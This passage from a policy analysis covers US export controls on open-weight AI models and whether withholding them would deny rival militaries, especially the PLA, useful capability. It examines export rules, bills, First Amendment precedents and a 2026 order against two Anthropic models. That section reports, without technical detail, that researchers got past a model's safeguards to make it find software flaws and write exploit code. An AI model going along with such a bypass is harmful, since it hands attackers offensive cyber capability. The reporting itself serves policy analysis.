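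Anthropic sells closed models and would gain commercially from limits on open ones, so it has no obvious motive to play down open models' importance to the PLA. But it also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, which makes Amodei's emphasis on it less persuasive.

Safety tests of this kind would also miss most of the military uses described in Chinese tenders and papers. Tests for biological weapons or autonomous hacking can identify a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but they would not flag one for being good at summarising intercepts, drafting orders or translating manuals. To deny the PLA help with such work, Washington would have to withhold nearly every good general-purpose model, and neither Amodei nor Özcan and colleagues ask for that.

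### The Pentagon's own use of open software

Rival armies are not the only ones that use open software. Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run on systems derived from Linux, according to CSIS, and open-source software is present in over 96 percent of civilian and military codebases. CSIS expects open-weight models to help the Pentagon in four ways:

- More companies could compete to supply AI, although training large models is so expensive that it favours a few big firms.
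- The Pentagon could hire a different contractor to maintain or retrain a system, because the original developer would not control the weights.
- Staff could run models on secure military networks and study their failures directly.
- Specialists could adapt models to jobs too unusual to interest a large commercial developer.

The Army has already paid more for access to the technical data needed to maintain its hardware. In a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it chose a new assault aircraft from a company that offered full access to this data over a bid that was $3.6 billion lower. CSIS argues that maintaining an AI system without its weights could be similarly difficult to maintaining hardware without such data.

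An advocate of restriction can reply that the Pentagon could get the weights it needs without the PLA getting them too, because a developer could deliver them under contract to the armed forces and selected allies. CSIS doubts that companies with closed models would let rival contractors modify their models. As a large customer, the Pentagon could insist, but it would probably have to pay more. A private delivery would also lack the improvements and bug reports that a public community produces.

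The comparison with Linux is also imperfect. Withers told NTIA that open weights provide only some of the benefits of open-source software. Programmers can read Linux's code to find out what it does, but they can't do the same with a model's billions of weights. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models and what they save. Its paper makes a plausible case that withholding open models would disadvantage the Pentagon, but does not estimate by how much.

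Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, found the weaponisation of models concerning and held their developers responsible for safeguarding them, according to Stassis (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. A company that publishes weights can safeguard a model only before release. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that refuse to work with the government. Both remarks are about how companies should behave, and neither includes an estimate of what a foreign army gains.

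### Whom a ban would stop

*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, published by Just Security in early 2025, argues that a ban on exporting open models would do great damage and provide little protection. Developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access. Foreign buyers could still get the weights through theft or intermediaries, as they have done with chips. The ban also would not address misuse inside the United States.

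Controls can be useful even if they leak. In Commey's model, a restriction that delays a rival by six months has some value. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work at the right chokepoints. A better argument against using a ban to stop China is that the PLA would still have Chinese substitutes even if nobody could evade the ban.

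Just Security's article also argues that a state like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller actors rely more on open ones. This suggests that a ban would do more to delay North Korea than China, if North Korea could not use a Chinese model instead. Instead of a ban, the article recommends assessing each model separately and giving only vetted researchers access to the riskiest ones, such as a model that could help design biological weapons.

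Despite their rhetoric, opponents of a blanket ban and advocates of tiered release would both publish ordinary models and hold back some dangerous ones. They differ mainly over which models are too dangerous to publish and who has to prove what.

### Leaving the field to Chinese models

If American companies released fewer open-weight models, some of their users would pay for closed American models and others would switch to Chinese open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party fear the switch to Chinese models. Their November 2026 report begins with the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about their equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think Chinese models could be even harder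 to remove, since companies can rename them and build them into other products.

The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The others cover tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) had already questioned whether the United States had a sufficient open-weight strategy. It did not want companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

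The committees investigated for seven months, drawing on company documents and classified briefings. Their findings are good evidence of why American companies choose Chinese models, but much weaker evidence of what a new American open model would add to the PLA, a question the committees did not set out to investigate. Still, two committees that regard Chinese AI as a security threat concluded that the United States needs more competitive open-weight models.

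Several think tanks agree with that conclusion. Williams (2026) warns in the CSIS analysis *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models worldwide and proposes a legal safe harbour for American releases. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

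Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that the country that supplies the default base model gains influence over technical standards and security. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a frontier model, so they adapt an open one to their own languages, laws and software. Developers have already made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article concedes that downloads do not by themselves lead to products or revenue.

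Allied armed forces may also come to rely on Chinese models. The South Korean team that trained a small model on American military doctrine started from Qwen, a Chinese model, although it could have used an American open model. This case does not show what would happen if American models were withheld, but with fewer of them available, more defence companies in allied countries would probably build on Chinese weights.

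Foreign developers already use American restrictions in their marketing. After Washington briefly placed export controls on two closed Anthropic models in June 2026, Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. The Japanese lab Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". These sales pitches do not show how many customers switched.

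How much users lose when a company withholds a model's weights also depends on how good the model is. If Amazon had not released Ergo's weights, a user who wanted the best open model would have lost little, because the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was better on general tests. A government agency barred from using Chinese software would have lost much more.

### If Beijing holds back its best models

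The argument that users will switch to Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to offer them. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing is moving towards a three-level system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

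In July, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. But the draft does not amount to a ban. AsiaOne reported that it would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

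Beijing also has reasons to keep its companies publishing open models. Cheung and Wang write that these models help China compensate for its shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Beijing therefore seems less likely to stop releases completely than to delay a few of the strongest models.

Both sides of the American debate can use this forecast. If Chinese releases stopped, American open weights would become more valuable to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which strengthens the case for withholding them. But companies and allied governments that depend on Chinese open models would also need a new supplier, which strengthens the case for publishing. Such a change could make a policy designed for China wrong for Iran within months.

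### Disagreements about facts

Experts disagree about how close Chinese open models are to the frontier. The R Street Institute describes GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. CAISI judged it about six months behind, so the estimated gap depends partly on the choice of tests.

A second factual dispute is over how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. The House committees consider it a major source, and Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Fedasiuk gives it less weight, tracing DeepSeek R1's efficiency gain mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and crediting Moonshot itself with the ability to coordinate swarms of agents. Neither side attributes much of China's recent progress to American open weights.

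The third concerns who benefits when everyone has a capability. Microsoft's open letter argues that broad access strengthens defenders. Amodei answers that the opposite is at least as likely in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Both could be right about their own examples, but those examples provide little evidence about military planning or logistics.

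### Disagreements about values

Better tests would narrow these disputes but not end the debate. CSET observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to emphasize the risks or benefits in the area they already care about most.

Suppose two officials agree that releasing a model has a one in twenty chance of giving North Korea a capability that would do 100 units of harm, and that it is certain to bring benefits worth 6 units. The expected harm is 5 units, so the first official would release the model. The second gives double weight to a military disaster, which raises the weighted harm to 10, and would withhold it. Further testing of the model would not resolve their disagreement unless it changed the odds.

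The burden of proof matters as much. If the benefits were worth only 4, NTIA's standard would probably still allow publication, because a harm of 5 does not substantially outweigh them. Özcan and colleagues would first require the developer to show that the model was safe, and a one in twenty chance of disaster might well be too high.

Some supporters of open weights would accept some military risk for non-military reasons. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, presents open weights as the only way for a user to truly own an AI model instead of using it on a company's terms. It also acknowledges that nobody can then keep the model from criminals. A person who values such independence highly may oppose restrictions despite good evidence that a release would slightly help a rival army.

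Khlaaf and her colleagues differ from both camps about whose harm counts. They are concerned about civilians whom any army, including the American and Israeli armed forces, might watch or attack. An estimate of what a release adds to the PLA does not cover most of that harm.

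## Export rules and bills on model weights

Current US export rules do not apply to model weights that anyone can download, so enforcing them more strictly would not keep American open weights from the PLA. BIS or Congress would have to change the rules first.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover nearly everything an American company might send abroad, though most of it needs no licence. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file to Shanghai is an export. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

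Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS lists sensitive items under codes, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A separate part of the regulations restricts exports to foreign military and military-intelligence users. These restrictions do not stop a PLA institute from downloading Amazon's Ergo, because they apply only to items that are "subject to" the regulations. If an item is outside the regulations, the exporter has no obligations under them, whoever the customer is.

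### The published exclusion

The key rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. Once Amazon had posted Ergo's weights, the export regulations no longer covered them, and a PLA institute could download them without anyone needing a licence.

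The exclusion covers only public weights, so the regulations still apply to weights that a developer gives only to selected partners. Other provisions restrict the help that Americans may give to foreign military-intelligence services, even when the software involved is public. An American engineer who fine-tuned Ergo for a PLA signals intelligence bureau could therefore break the law, although the bureau's own engineers could do the same work without an American licence.

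The wording about dissemination could also bring a model back under the regulations if its developer tried to keep it from the PLA. Llama's ban on military use limits what people do with the model, not whom they pass it to. But if a developer forbade downloaders to pass its weights to foreign armies, a strict reader of the rule might conclude that the weights no longer counted as published.

BIS itself could narrow the exclusion. By their own terms, the regulations describe how far the government has used its legal authority over exports, which may extend further. BIS has already made two exceptions, one for some public encryption software and one for files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, and both remain subject to the regulations. An exception for powerful model weights could be just as short.

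Enforcing it would be harder. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. The encryption rules suggest what a ban might involve. For encryption software that is still controlled, posting a file where people abroad can download it counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions. For some products, the publisher must check the internet address of most foreign systems that request the file, to keep out foreign governments, and make each recipient acknowledge the export controls. A PLA officer with a home internet connection could meet both requirements, and one copy would be enough for the whole army. To have much effect, an exception for weights would have to end anonymous downloads. Even then, the PLA would lose only what Ergo does better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models.

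### The AI Diffusion Rule

The only general export control the US government has written for model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), did not cover open weights. Usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule based its controls on computing power. *Curbing Code*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, had reported early signs that Biden administration officials would take this approach.

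Most of the rule was about chips, but it also created a control category for weights, 4E091. The category covered the weights of any closed model trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, a total that included fine-tuning but not collecting the training data. BIS chose this measure because performance tends to rise with computing, and because developers set a computing budget before they start training. It acknowledged that better measures might appear. A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations.

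Developers needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse licences, except for 18 allies and partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS argued that the rules had to be strict because weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could give a hostile group permanent access to everything the model can do.

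The rule also covered foreign closed models trained on chips subject to American export rules. Transfers to a new user within one country can also require a licence, so in theory a Beijing company would have needed an American licence to give such a model's weights to the PLA, though it seems very unlikely that the company would have applied for one.

#### Why BIS excluded open weights

The White House promised in its fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way". BIS explained that it knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought publication did more good than harm for the time being, since open weights let small research groups study safety,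 governments test for risks, and small companies build specialised products, including many of the leading translation programs.

Another reason BIS gave for not controlling smaller models, whether open or closed, was that a control would be ineffective. Data centres around the world already held models below the threshold, and foreign developers offered their own. Opponents of restriction now make essentially the same argument, that substitutes are available, about much stronger models.

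Under the exclusion, a developer could post the weights of a controlled model for the whole world, including the PLA, without a licence. Selling the same weights to a Brazilian company required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exclusion left most open-source AI development outside the export control regime.

#### How an open release would have freed closed models

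BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. Officials at the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would use a range of common benchmarks to identify the most capable published model, then estimate how many operations were needed to train a model that good. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence.

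Suppose, with invented numbers, that $K$ is $0.4\times10^{26}$. The exemption makes no difference, because the control starts only at $10^{26}$. Suppose a company then publishes a much better open model, and officials estimate that matching it would take $3\times10^{26}$ operations.

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed before the open release? | Licence needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
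| Closed model A | $0.8\times10^{26}$ | No | No |
| Closed model B | $2\times10^{26}$ | Yes | No |
| Closed model C | $5\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |
| The new open model | $3\times10^{26}$ | Yes, while its weights are private | No |

The release also gives more freedom to companies that fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. Under the rule, they could add this many operations without coming under control:

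$$\max\left(2\times10^{25},\ 0.25K\right).$$

Before the release the allowance is $2\times10^{25}$ operations, and afterwards it is $7.5\times10^{25}$.

Read literally, the calculation would put model B back under control if better training methods later cut $K$ to $1.5\times10^{26}$, even though neither B nor the open model had changed.

The best published model could be foreign. If officials applied the exemption today, a Chinese release such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could free American closed models from control. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about two months to match Claude Fable 5.1, so a closed model that needed a licence in September 2026 might not have needed one in November.

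The exemption is therefore a rough test of marginal uplift. It would have kept controls on the closed weights for which a rival army had no full public substitute. American laboratories do not sell such weights to the PLA anyway, so the main benefit would have been protection from theft through the security conditions on foreign data centres. But BIS put no new limits on using closed models through a hosted service, so the rule did not restrict distillation.

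### After May 2025

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. BIS also published guidance on chips, including how to prevent their diversion and how export rules apply when customers use them to train AI models.

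A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished repealing it. GAO also found that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

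BIS sent a final AI Action Plan rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's provision on models trained abroad in mid-August. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that the government has five years to pursue violations, so a company that relies on the promise of non-enforcement takes some risk.

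No general control on weights has replaced 4E091. In June 2026 BIS restricted two closed Anthropic models. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that it used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. The 2025 rule excludes open weights, so they are unaffected whether or not BIS enforces it.

### Bills in Congress

#### The ENFORCE Act

In 2024, Michael McCaul supported the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act). It would have given BIS explicit power to require licences for exports of AI systems that pose a serious risk to national security, and for some related work by Americans with foreigners. The bill's examples of such systems included those that make it much easier to build biological or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

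The definition also covered systems that somebody could foreseeably modify to do these things. Anyone can fine-tune open weights, so an open model that refused every dangerous request at release could still have qualified. BIS could have used the bill to write a rule banning open models, though the bill itself did not ban them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024. The full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It could have denied the PLA some of the best open models in 2024, when many of them were American. A rule under the same powers today would still leave the PLA with Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

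#### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a broader bill in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban exporting AI technology and intellectual property to China and importing Chinese AI. It would also bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI companies and from most joint research. Violators could face criminal penalties under export law of up to 20 years in prison.

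The bill makes no clear exception for published weights. A developer cannot publish weights openly and keep them from China, so American companies would probably have to stop publishing them. Iran, Russia and North Korea would lose access too, although the bill does not mention them.

American users might lose access to Chinese models because of the bill's import ban, but the PLA would still have all of them. Under the ban, for example, Hugging Face's response team could not lawfully have imported GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 intrusion, while attackers in China could have run the model freely. Congress has not passed the bill.

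#### The 2026 proposals

Newer proposals would regulate powerful models at home instead of banning exports to particular countries. On December 4, 2026, Transformer described three major ones, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What stands out for a company that publishes weights |
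|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Schiff's requirement would matter most for open weights, because officials would decide before the release became irreversible. Liability could also be a greater risk for developers of open models, because they cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies. That risk would depend largely on whether courts held developers responsible for models that others had altered.

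A regulator with these powers might block an American model that could help almost anyone build a biological weapon. But like the safety tests that Amodei wants, it would let most militarily useful models through, and it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the next Kimi. The proposals could therefore deny a rival army a dangerous capability only while American open models had it and Chinese ones did not. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

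#### The executive branch

The June 2026 executive order on AI did not bring published weights under export control. In mid-August, the exclusion for published material still had the wording BIS last amended in April 2024. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would keep a model from a foreign army only if officials could delay or stop its release after it failed a review.

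Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. This might hurt Moonshot's foreign business, but the PLA could still get a model from Beijing without an American company's permission.

### Controls before publication and upstream

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Under the regulations, the two obvious candidates are acting while the weights are still private and restricting the chips and computing services that foreign developers need to train their own models.

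The June letter to Anthropic suggests that BIS can move quickly against a private model without a new law. It is less clear whether such a letter could prevent publication. A company might argue that it needs no licence to post the weights, because posting them would take them outside the regulations. BIS could remove the doubt by amending the exclusion, as it did for gun files. To control a model before publication, BIS would also have to identify the right model in time, which is difficult if nobody has compared it with its Chinese substitutes.

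Chips and remote computing are easier to control because the supplier keeps dealing with identifiable customers.

| | Chips | Remote computing | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user gets | Hardware | Time on somebody else's hardware | A file |
| Can the user make more copies? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the supplier cut off the user later? | Rarely | Yes | No |
| American rule in December 2026 | Licences, with case-by-case review of some sales to China | Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies | None |

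#### The chip rules

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened part of the chip controls by ending the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The total processing power exported may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to military or intelligence users and describe how the buyer will keep such users from renting them remotely.

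These conditions would keep chips from going directly to the PLA but still let them reach the laboratories whose models the PLA uses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power for training frontier models. It finds no sign that the sales have changed China's plans to replace American chips.

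BIS has kept other restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. That requirement dates from 2023 and does not depend on the Diffusion Rule.

#### Remote computing

A Chinese laboratory that cannot import enough chips can rent them abroad. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS then issued a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported.

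The Institute for Security and Technology describes a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much computing power foreign users accumulate and what they do with it. Such a rule takes more work to run than a ban on shipments, because a data centre has to know its customers for as long as it serves them.

The rule may affect rival armies more than any bill on open weights, because it could slow the supply of Chinese substitutes. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Russia, Iran and North Korea would then also wait longer for better Chinese models.

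But the same delay would make American open models more valuable to them. In Commey's model, raising a rival's expected wait for a substitute from six months to a year increases its gain from an American release, measured a year later, from 13.5 to 37 percent of the capability's value. An administration that slowed Chinese laboratories would therefore have more reason to worry about what American companies publish, but under the present rules it would still have no licence requirement to apply.

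### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American developer could argue that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment, but no court has settled whether weights are speech. The closest precedents come from lawsuits brought in the 1990s by two men who wanted to publish encryption programs.

#### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before speaking, and found that it lacked firm deadlines and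 adequate court review.

The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The ruling is also a weak precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges issued a new decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that code also performs functions, which the government may sometimes regulate. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the licence rules were lawful.

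#### Applying the cases to weights

Model weights are not much like a musical score. No programmer writes them number by number, and no expert can read billions of them to learn what their developer thinks. They are mostly useful for running a model. The government already makes a similar argument about encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value, according to the control list reprinted in the bureau's rule.

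A developer could reply that researchers examine weights to learn how a model represents facts, why it fails and whether its safety measures work, and that they cannot fully check one another's results without them. BIS also weakened the government's argument slightly by putting 4E091 in the group of its control list reserved for technology, which in export law means technical information. Other parts of a release, such as training recipes and papers, are easier to defend as speech than weights. A ban on weights alone might therefore survive in court but leave much of the indirect uplift in place.

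Judges could also decide that weights are speech and still allow restrictions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court found the order lawful because it targeted what the program did.

#### Licences with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. These protections would make the system less likely to fail if a court later decided that weights are speech.

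The Supreme Court described the usual protections for speech that requires a license in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and to prevent a showing he must promptly go to court and prove his case. For a model like Ergo, officials might have 30 days to test the weights, after which they would have to let Amazon publish them or ask a judge to block publication.

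Under present export law, the applicant needs permission before exporting, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the ordinary rules on challenging an agency in court. Congress would probably have to write a separate procedure to treat weights differently.

Such a procedure would also force the government to produce evidence about substitutes. Under the test in *Junger*, officials must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". Courts often defer to the government on national security, so officials might win with less evidence than a scientist would want. But Amazon's lawyers could point out that the PLA can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The government would then need to show that Ergo does some military task better than Kimi does.

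## What happened when Washington restricted software and models

As far as is publicly known, the US government has never used export controls to stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. Reddie (2026) wrote in late June, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, that open-weight models had avoided such restrictions, and Reflection's Beam and Amazon's Ergo have come out since. A blocked release could have stayed secret, though, because BIS can send its "is-informed" letters confidentially and a developer that dropped a release after getting one might never mention it. By October the administration had an unpublished framework for AI models, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

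There is no direct case, so an analyst has to reason from similar ones. The closest are a June 2026 order against two closed Anthropic models, the 1990s controls on encryption software, and the current controls on chips.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

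| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| June 13 | Zhipu opens GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| June 16 | Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
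| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order to Anthropic by writing that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

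The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat.

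Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could get whatever the bypass offered from Moonshot's model instead.

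Anthropic wanted its product back, and its tests covered only what Amazon had found, not what a wider bypass might have allowed. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so a hostile service would have gained more from it, but only a few trusted partners had access.

On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. An official would have to answer the second question to estimate marginal uplift before imposing a control.

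The Commerce Department withdrew the order after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

No public evidence shows that the order kept any army from doing anything. A PLA unit using Fable through a middleman would have lost access for less than three weeks, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

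### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Foreign users of Fable get answers from Anthropic's servers but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not an export, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations and has held that a technology is not "released" merely because someone could access it.

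Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can distil the model. The essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, yet the regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also finds that the order does not match the rule Lutnick cited, which covers military-intelligence users from particular countries, not all foreigners.

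Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the theory that a model's dangerous answers could themselves be controlled technology. He thinks export law fits model weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. A legal company sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

This dispute would be unlikely to arise with an open-weight model, because a foreigner who downloads the weights clearly receives the technology. The government's difficulty would instead be the exclusion for published material. The practical difference is even larger, because Anthropic controlled every running copy of its model and so could obey within hours, then restore the service when the government changed its mind. A similar letter to Amazon a week after it published Ergo would have come too late. The June order is therefore a better precedent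 for delaying a release than for reversing one.

### Whether Chinese developers gained

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order helped America's rivals. They describe Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day as a market response to the order, along with models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese lab Sakana.

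The order can't have caused these models to exist. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Saturday morning, Beijing time, too late for anyone to train a 753-billion-parameter model for release that day. It could have affected the launch date and the advertising. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch unusual and suspects opportunism, but links it to a different grievance, Anthropic's hidden safeguards against some AI research. Only subscribers got the model that day, and Willison (2026) confirms in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the weights followed on June 16. At most, the order probably brought the launch forward by a few days and gave Zhipu a sales pitch.

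Usage data can show whether customers moved. Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to hundreds of models, and a blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), collected its traffic figures for June. The third row of the table totals the figures for Zhipu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
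| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI and Google together | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

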